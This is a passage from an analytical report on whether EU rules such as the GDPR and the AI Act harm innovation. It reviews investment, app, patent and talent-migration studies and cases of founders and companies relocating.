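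The GDPR had no matching subsidies for privacy technology, which makes it a cleaner case. After it took effect, patents in computer security and encryption grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States. What Tomić and Dragičević call high-quality patents grew faster in the EU, by 70.9% against 44.2%. But they count a patent as high-quality if its applicants come from more than one country or its inventors from at least three countries. A team spread across three EU countries would therefore qualify, but not one spread across three American states. The EU's faster growth on this measure may reflect more cooperation between European neighbours as much as better inventions.

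### American investors after the GDPR

Researchers have studied the effects of the GDPR for much longer, and their early results show the risk of drawing conclusions quickly. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) released their first estimates, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, six months after the law took effect. ITIF, an American think tank critical of the GDPR, summarised them in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), reporting that investment had fallen by more than 50% and the number of deals by 18%. According to its publisher, INFORMS, the journal version used almost a year of data after the GDPR and still found a major reduction in monthly deals compared with the United States and the rest of the world.

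Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman later studied the question again with other colleagues, using data from 2014 to 2019. The NBER, the American economics research organisation that issued their paper, summarised an early version based on 97,717 deals in *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). After May 2018, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by EU investors did not fall significantly. The researchers estimated the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year. European companies raised roughly €42 billion a year in venture capital between 2020 and 2025, but the market was smaller when the GDPR took effect, so the loss was a larger share of it then.

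The details fit the explanation that the GDPR made young companies harder for distant investors to judge. Companies that depended on data lost the most, as did those raising money for the first time, which investors know least about. The typical distance between the lead investor and the company fell by 14%. The share of European deals that combined American investors with EU investors, who know the local rules, rose by 37 percentage points. The Americans' retreat weakened over time, which suggests that they partly adapted.

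Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, the current version of the paper, use a stricter method called *triple difference*. It adds a comparison between industries that use a lot of data and industries that use little. In the invented example below, each group starts with 100 financing rounds:

| | EU after the law | US after the law | EU change minus US change |
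|---|---|---|---|
| Data-heavy industries | 90 | 120 | −30 |
| Other industries | 105 | 115 | −10 |

Other industries also did worse in the EU, by 10 rounds, which a general American boom or a general European problem can explain. The method subtracts those 10 rounds and attributes only the remaining 20 to the GDPR. It would fail if something other than the GDPR hit Europe's data-heavy industries in particular. It would also exaggerate the loss if American investors moved their money to other European industries.

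The result is a relative decline of 19.2% in rounds with American investors and no EU investor, in the exposed European industries. The figure excludes rounds in which Americans join EU investors, so it does not mean that venture capital in Europe fell by a fifth. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in the earlier version that such partnerships partly made up for the decline. American investors also led fewer rounds, which may matter more for founders than the money, because the lead investor examines a company, negotiates the terms and often takes a seat on the board.

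Jia and Wagman, who co-wrote the earlier version, acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, an American policy group. However, readers can inspect the method, and the finding has become narrower and more careful with each version.

### Apps, data use and profits

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Some of the apps that left probably relied on data that users never knowingly gave, so their exit was partly an intended effect of the law. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which would have become popular.

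*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing company to estimate that the GDPR led EU firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than comparable American firms. This finding is especially relevant to AI because developers need data and computing to train models. The study does not show how much of the missing data would have been useful for training.

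Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente found that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% on average at firms subject to the GDPR, Ion reports. The losses were concentrated among small and medium-sized companies, while large technology firms such as Google and Facebook showed no measurable effect. This supports the founders' complaint that regulation favours large companies. Frey and Presidente caution that part of the loss may be a one-time cost of adapting, and that they did not count the value of better privacy to individuals.

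*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) called the evidence on whether the GDPR stifles innovation weak and inconclusive. It relied partly on interviews with German start-ups whose business depends on personal data, and these gave evidence both for and against such an effect. Most of the larger statistical studies were still new at the time or appeared later, and they provide much stronger evidence of a negative effect on small, data-dependent companies.

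### Which lessons carry over to the AI Act

EU companies that build AI have to follow the GDPR today, so these studies directly support Fouquet's frequent complaint that European rules in general do harm. They are only an imperfect precedent for the effects of the AI Act.

| Feature | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies serving the EU | Covered | Covered |
| Fixed costs that weigh on small firms | Yes | Yes, mainly for high-risk products |
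| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover | 7% for banned practices, 3% for most other breaches |
| Companies affected | Nearly all | A minority with significant duties |
| Research before a product's release | Covered if it uses personal data | Mostly exempt |
| Existing products | Had to comply from the first day | High-risk systems mostly exempt until the design changes |
| Check before the first sale | None in general | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems |

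The mechanism that Jin and Leccese's team describe should apply well to the EU's AI rules. A Californian investor who has to judge whether a Dutch start-up's product is high-risk faces the same kind of problem as one who had to judge a start-up's handling of personal data in 2018. First-time founders with high-risk products should again suffer most, and a European co-investor who knows the law should again help.

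The findings on data and apps apply less well to the AI Act. The GDPR limits the use of personal data, which many companies rely on every day, while the AI Act mostly regulates certain finished products rather than what goes into them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* argued that the damage to European innovation could be much larger if the Act covered research, because laboratories would probably move abroad. The final law exempts most research, so Europe avoids this risk unless the Commission interprets the exemption narrowly after the incidents of summer 2026.

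The 2022 paper also mentions that if the Act makes it harder to enter the EU market, companies that have already succeeded there face fewer rivals and can expect safer profits. That could attract investment to established firms while new ones struggle, and a study of total investment would not show this shift.

The AI Act will probably affect the economy as a whole less than the GDPR did, because it burdens far fewer companies. But it could affect a start-up with a high-risk product more, since the company can't sell that product until the assessment is complete.

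### What counts as AI activity

All these studies depend on counts of AI companies, patents or jobs, and the counts differ widely. The thesis on foundings used more than 55,000 start-ups from Crunchbase. interface's *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models* used 24,468 from Dealroom, for the EU, Switzerland, Britain and the United States between 2012 and 2025. The Dealroom set includes only companies that are still active, so it omits failures. Many software companies also began to call themselves AI companies after ChatGPT. If American companies did so faster, Europe would seem to fall behind even if what companies built had not changed.

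*Measuring AI innovation with trademark data* (2026) found that the Italian firms that registered AI trademarks, which usually means they were bringing a product to market, were not the same firms that applied for AI patents. A law about products could therefore delay launches without changing the patent counts that Tomić and Dragičević used.

The most fundamental criticism concerns the ready-made indices that international organisations publish. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examined the AI hiring index of the OECD, which uses data from the professional network LinkedIn. In simplified form:

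hiring index = growth of AI hiring − growth of all hiring

If AI hiring grows by 10% and all hiring by 5%, the index is 5. If AI hiring shrinks by 5% and all hiring by 10%, the index is also 5. The OECD does not publish the two parts, so nobody outside can tell a boom from a slump. Statistical controls do not solve this. When researchers relate the index to an outcome such as employment, the result mixes three things:

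- the true effect of AI hiring
- the tendency of AI hiring to rise and fall more, or less, than other hiring over the business cycle
- events that affect AI hiring and employment at the same time

That leaves one equation with three unknowns, and Bertamini and colleagues prove that any result is compatible with any true effect, including no effect. Publishing the total growth in hiring would solve the second problem but not the third.

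In the typical European country, the index stood at 3.43 in 2020, fell to −1.31 in 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and stayed negative until 2023. It then rose to 6.80 in 2024, the year the Act entered into force, and 7.96 in 2025. Someone could blame the Act by citing only the figures up to 2023, or credit it by citing only those from 2024 on. But the index doesn't show whether AI hiring or hiring in general changed.

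Bertamini and colleagues also compared two downloads of the same index. Of the 208 country-year values that appear in both, at least 81 were positive in one download and negative in the other, though the OECD had not announced a revision. Their main analysis covered 24 countries but relied so heavily on Estonia, Latvia and Türkiye that, by one measure, the data were equivalent to little more than two independent cases. An effect would have had to be about two to four and a half times as large as their estimate for them to detect it reliably.

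The AI Act is even harder to study this way because it took effect in all 27 member states at once, so researchers can't compare members that have it with members that don't. Bertamini and colleagues did include a score for AI policy, which gave a country one point for having the Act in force, and found no link between the score and employment growth. Given these limits, that result provides almost no evidence about the Act's effects.

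### The evidence in order of strength

| Rank | Evidence | Result | Main reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jin and colleagues on American investors | GDPR reduced certain rounds by 19.2% | Compares industries as well as regions, but concerns another law |
| 2 | Studies of data use, apps and profits | GDPR reduced all three | Large effects on different outcomes, but another law and few measured benefits |
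| 3 | Graham and Nur Akcan on healthcare | Mostly no significant change | About the AI Act and one relevant industry, but could miss moderate effects |
| 4 | Thesis on 55,000 start-ups | Fewer EU foundings relative to the US | About the AI Act and founders, but overlaps with ChatGPT |
| 5 | Tomić and Dragičević on patents and research | No sign of suppression | One year of AI patents after the proposal; the 2% concerns other rules |
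| 6 | Ion on France and Britain | Adoption 35 points lower | Two countries and an implausible effect |

The choice between the thesis and the healthcare study for third place is close. The thesis measures what Fouquet is worried about, while the healthcare study covers a small part of the economy. But the healthcare study is less likely to be distorted by the boom in chatbots, and including more start-ups does not correct that distortion.

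The order also affects how to combine the results. The thesis and the LSE paper could both be wrong about the AI Act for different reasons, so the truth need not lie between their findings. The GDPR studies give reason to expect some harm to young companies with high-risk products, but none of the studies supports a particular estimate of its size.

### What data after December 2027 could show

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, researchers can use a triple difference to estimate their effect. They could compare start-ups that sell hiring or credit software with start-ups whose products face almost no duties, in the EU and in the United States, before and after the deadline. This would remove the effects of a general American boom and of Europe's shortage of capital, provided that each affects both kinds of start-up equally.

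The staggered deadlines will also help researchers study the rules' effects, because from December 2027 to August 2028 hiring software will have to comply but AI in regulated products will not yet have to. Outsiders will also be able to use the EU database to make their first proper count of high-risk systems, which may settle whether the Commission was right to assume that 5 to 15% of AI systems are high-risk.

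Researchers should wait before judging the rules' effects. Companies have reason to launch products before the deadline, so a dip in launches in early 2028 may only mean that products came out in 2027 instead. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so those filed in December 2027 will appear around June 2029. The first estimates of the GDPR's effects, made after half a year, were much larger than later ones.

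The number of start-ups may turn out to be the tightest limit. A triple difference compares eight groups: two kinds of product, two regions and two periods. If each group contains *n* newly founded companies, random variation alone gives the result a margin of uncertainty, the standard error, of about:

standard error ≈ √(8 ÷ *n*)

An effect usually has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for researchers to have a good chance of detecting it. With 100 start-ups in each group, they could reliably detect the Act's effect only if it cut foundings by more than half. To detect a 20% loss, they would need about 1,260 in each group, and Europe may need several years to produce that many start-ups with high-risk products. A 2029 study that finds no significant change could therefore rule out a collapse in foundings but not a 20% loss.

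## Whether founders, engineers and products leave Europe

A more direct way to check Fouquet's warning about entrepreneurs is to look at who has left Europe and why. People who speak of an exodus often mix up founders who move, companies that shift their headquarters, engineers who take jobs abroad, and foreign products that reach Europe late or never. These don't always happen together, since a company can reincorporate in the United States while its founders and nearly all its staff stay in Stockholm.

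### Headquarters that move abroad

The best-known figure comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Between 2008 and 2021, 40 of the EU's 147 "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States, according to the passage Legal Dive quotes. That is 27%, which Draghi rounds to "close to 30%". In *Draghi's Report* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), he blames "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" for hindering growing companies and leading many founders to seek American venture capital.

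The AI Act can have played almost no part in these moves, because the Commission proposed it only in the last year of the period. The share also overstates how often start-ups leave. Companies that move to the United States can raise more money there, which makes them more likely to become unicorns, so movers are overrepresented among unicorns. Draghi puts the share for growing companies in general at about 10%.

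Atomico, a London venture capital firm, more recently surveyed over 2,500 founders, investors and others in European technology. Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2025) reports that 15% of the founders had moved their headquarters to another country, and 42% had considered it but stayed. Of those who moved, 57% went to the United States, or about 9% of all the founders surveyed. Half of the movers gave access to capital as the main reason, and around 40% said customers were a big consideration. Founders who have left Europe for good may not answer a survey about European technology, so the true share of movers could be higher.

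The most detailed evidence on motives is the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026). The bank, which belongs to the EU's member states, had consultants contact 440 companies and used 71 of the interviews. Of those 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to Britain. Their main reasons were access to markets and funding, whatever their industry or size. The most important immediate trigger was that American investors prefer, and often require, a company registered in the United States. Investors had explicitly asked 11 of the companies to move, and several other founders expected such a request in a later funding round.

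All 71 companies had moved only in part and kept their research and engineering in the EU. Many had done a "Delaware flip", in which the founders create a parent company in the US state of Delaware and make the European company its subsidiary. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) describes such flips as common in early funding rounds, partly because they attract American venture capital. Some of the American companies in the bank's study were little more than shells that made the business look American to investors and customers.

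A flip to a US parent company gives founders a legal form that American investors know and simpler rules on shares and stock options. It does not exempt them from the AI Act, which covers anyone who sells in the EU. Europe still loses from flips because it is "losing control over where value is captured", as Vasco Pereira da Silva of the lobby group Allied for Startups said in Science|Business' *Targeted tax incentives and labour reform are among changes that could keep*.

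The European Investment Bank's study lists regulation, including the AI Act, among the reasons founders gave for leaving. Many founders thought the Act slows down experiments when a young company most needs speed. They also complained about the GDPR, compulsory visits to a notary, monthly tax filings in Germany and strict rules on dismissing staff. The bank does not report how many of them named the AI Act. It also interviewed almost nobody who had stayed, so it can't show whether the companies that left were more worried about the rules than the rest. Some founders praised the flexible licensing of the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but only one of the 71 companies had moved to Dubai and none to Saudi Arabia.

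### Founders who stay

Atomico's figures on people look better for Europe than its figures on headquarters. In 2025, 81% of European AI founders stayed in Europe, up from 74% in 2016, according to Capital Riesgo's *State of European Tech 2025 report*. Between those years, the GDPR took effect and the EU adopted the AI Act. The share who stayed might have risen further without those laws, but it is hard to describe this as an exodus. *Europe at a crossroads* (2025), from the Croatian venture capital association CVCA, adds that more than 27,000 Europeans founded technology companies in 2025, a record and nearly 60% more than in 2023.

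Still, 70% of founders in the same survey found Europe too restrictive for a young technology company, with market fragmentation among the largest obstacles, according to *State of European Tech 2025* from the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In October 2026 the regional head of Amazon's cloud business warned that regulation, scarce funding and a lack of skills were leading start-ups to consider moving (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus as regulation, funding and skill gaps hamper AI*). Amazon deals with many start-ups as customers, but it is also a large company subject to EU rules. In Atomico's survey, for each founder who had left, nearly three had considered leaving but stayed.

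None of these counts includes every lost founder. Some Europeans register their company in the United States from the start, so no headquarters moves. The founders of Remote, which helps employers hire staff abroad, chose San Francisco over the Netherlands in 2019 because of heavy regulation, according to IO+'s *European tech exodus*. The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so the founders must have meant other rules.

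### Lovable, Langdock and Bird

Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, grew large in Stockholm with a Swedish founder, a Swedish team and Swedish early investors, but it is incorporated in Delaware. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network says this is entirely because raising money is easier in America (Batista Cabanas and Heinz, in *AI power play*). That is Parsons's explanation, not Lovable's. Lovable's co-founder Anton Osika signed the 2025 letter asking for a pause to the AI Act, but he kept building the company in Sweden. Mistral is the clearer case of a company that stayed in Europe, since its legal seat is there too, in France.

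Langdock, a Berlin start-up founded in 2023, shows that headquarters can be misleading. It sells companies a chatbot that gives their staff access to several AI models, and it handles the data-protection contracts. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, said in Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025) that moving to the United States was "still on the table". He found the American market more dynamic and thought Germany was poor at turning research into products. He did not blame the AI Act, but said that European customers worry more about regulation and data than American ones, which gives them a reason to buy a product like Langdock's.

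In June 2026 it emerged that an American parent company owned all of the German AI start-up Langdock. By September the founders had replaced it with a holding company registered in Germany, a move that Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) calls "highly unusual". Langdock now wants to become a large European cloud provider, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Gegen den Trend* (2026) reports plans for its own data centre. The Swiss lawyer Martin Steiger is sceptical. His *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026) points out that it is still unclear who controls the company, and that its service runs mostly on American infrastructure. Its most prominent investors are also American. One of them, the start-up programme Y Combinator, normally invests only in companies registered in the United States or a few other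 non-EU countries, which may explain the American parent. Langdock's business never left Germany, since the same German subsidiary has run the service under both parent companies, but a count of headquarters would record a return.

Bird, a Dutch company whose software handles messages between businesses and their customers, comes closest to Fouquet's description. In February 2025 its chief executive, Robert Vis, announced that it would move most of its operations out of the Netherlands. He listed his reasons in TNW's *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’* (2025) as "the AI Act, financing, compensation, taxes, employment law". Bird planned three new offices in the United States and others in Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul, but kept an office in Lithuania and its tax base in the Netherlands. It had just cut about a third of its staff, partly because of new AI tools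 and partly to move its teams closer to customers in America and Asia.

Vis named the AI Act first, but heise online's *Bird leaves EU* notes that his criticism was not very specific. Bird's new AI product was a chatbot that answers customers' questions and sorts sales enquiries. The Act normally requires such a chatbot only to make clear that it is a machine, and this duty began 18 months after Vis's announcement. Either he expected much heavier duties than the law contains, or he was expressing a wider frustration with Europe. His other four reasons concern money and staff, which affect a messaging company every day.

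### AI specialists in both directions

The AI Act places no duties on engineers personally, but it could still drive them away if it left Europe with fewer or poorer employers. ASML's Roger Dassen has similarly attributed the pull of Silicon Valley to the number of good technology jobs there.

For years, AI talent flowed mostly out of Europe. Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that three quarters of Europeans who do a doctorate in AI at an American university stay in the United States for at least five years. In January Euronews (2026) still described a substantial net outflow of senior AI professionals from Europe. Sifted's *Europe’s tech talent inflow collapses amid anti-immigration push* (2025) reports that Europe gains more technology workers of all kinds than it loses, but that the surplus halved from 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024. Among senior staff the surplus was close to zero. The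 American surplus also fell, from 48,000 to 29,000.

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) used the public profiles of more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals and found that, for the first time in years, more of them were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Its data run to September 2025, later than Atomico's, which may partly explain why their findings differ. Europe could also be gaining AI specialists overall while still losing some of its most experienced ones.

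American policy probably explains much of the change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. The level a year earlier, as a share of the 2017 level, must therefore have been:

11% ÷ 20% = 55%

Almost half of the decline came in a single year, when the US government was making visas more expensive and harder to get. BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026) finds a similar shift among people with doctorates in all fields. They moved between countries 19% less than before, and English-speaking destinations lost ground to continental Europe.

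The differences within Europe are the best evidence on the AI Act, because the same law applies in every member state. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, Interface's data show these changes in the number of AI researchers and engineers in 2025:

| Country | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Italy | +117% |
| Netherlands | +87% |
| Germany | +65% |
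| Spain | +38% |
| Sweden | +28% |
| Poland | −9% |
| France | −45% |

Some of these swings are too large to take literally. France is very unlikely to have lost nearly half of its AI engineers in the year when Mistral raised €1.7 billion, and changes in how people describe their jobs online may account for part of the result. But French visas for salaried workers also fell by 15.9% in 2025, so France may still have lost some AI engineers. A law that France shares with Germany does not explain the differences between countries. Interface points to visas and, for France, to financing. The Netherlands, where ASML recruits, has the EU's highest concentration of AI researchers and engineers per inhabitant.

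### Products that arrive late or not at all

European users and developers can also lose out when foreign companies withhold products. DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024) describes two cases from the summer of 2024 that are still the usual examples. Apple delayed three features because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that makes the largest platforms open up to competitors. Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Google had earlier withheld its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini.

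| Product | Law at issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | GDPR | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after most other countries |
| Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features | DMA | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones |
| iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer | DMA | Still unavailable in the EU in September 2025 |
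| Meta's Llama models that process images | Mainly GDPR | Licence excluded EU companies in 2024, and again for Llama 4 in April 2025 |

Meta's statement did not name a law, but its dispute with European regulators at the time was about training models on users' posts, which the GDPR governs. The AI Act was not the main obstacle in any of the four cases. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did threaten to "cease operating" in the EU if the company could not comply with the future Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI has since signed the code of practice for general-purpose models.

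A Bulgarian or Dutch start-up loses little if iPhone owners wait five months for a writing tool, but a delay to Llama could hurt it if it wants to build a product on the model. Asparuh Koev, who runs the logistics software company Transmetrics in Sofia, feared that Europeans stuck with older models would lose their own market to Americans. He had ignored years of advice to move to the United States. Developers had alternatives to Llama, including an image model that Mistral released in September 2024.

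Some people hope that missing American products leave room for European ones. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia told DW that this was "make-believe", because a small company can hardly comply where Meta's large legal team has failed. His point is fair for the GDPR, which applies to nearly everyone. It does not apply to Apple's features, because the DMA binds only a few very large companies and a start-up could offer the same features without having to comply with it.

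### ASML's own choice

Around the time he warned in March 2025 that leading companies might leave Europe, Fouquet said of ASML on Dutch television that "the likelihood that we stay is extremely high". Van Gerven thinks leaving was never realistic for a company with so many European suppliers. By then, ASML had pressed the Dutch authorities into agreeing to a large support package and had almost committed itself to expanding around Eindhoven. In 2024 the government had promised €2.5 billion, mainly for housing, transport, training and the electricity grid in the region.

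ASML broke ground on a new campus in September 2026, which fits that plan. The company needed homes and roads for its staff, enough power, and permission to hire engineers from abroad. AI rules were not part of the bargain. The episode is also a reason to be cautious about other executives' warnings, because a company can talk about leaving to get better conditions for staying.

### How much of the movement comes from AI rules

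Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, told DW that highly valued start-ups leave "because of the compliance cost of the market". The founders' own answers give little support to so simple an explanation. Atomico's survey allows a rough upper limit. About 9% of the founders had moved their headquarters to the United States, and 49% of all movers gave a main reason other than capital. If that share also holds for those who went to the United States:

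15% × 57% × 49% ≈ 4%

About 4% of the founders surveyed moved to the United States mainly for something other than capital. This group includes everyone who went for customers, lower taxes or family reasons, and those who objected to European laws of any kind. Founders who left mainly because of the AI Act can only be a fraction of this group, and no survey shows how large.

The limit does not cover indirect effects. If the Act lowers the price that investors offer, some founders who said they moved for capital moved partly because of the rules. The limit also leaves out people who gave up an idea for a high-risk product and founded something else in the same city, as the maker of the brain-pressure software was considering. Europe would lose a product, but the founder would still count as having stayed.
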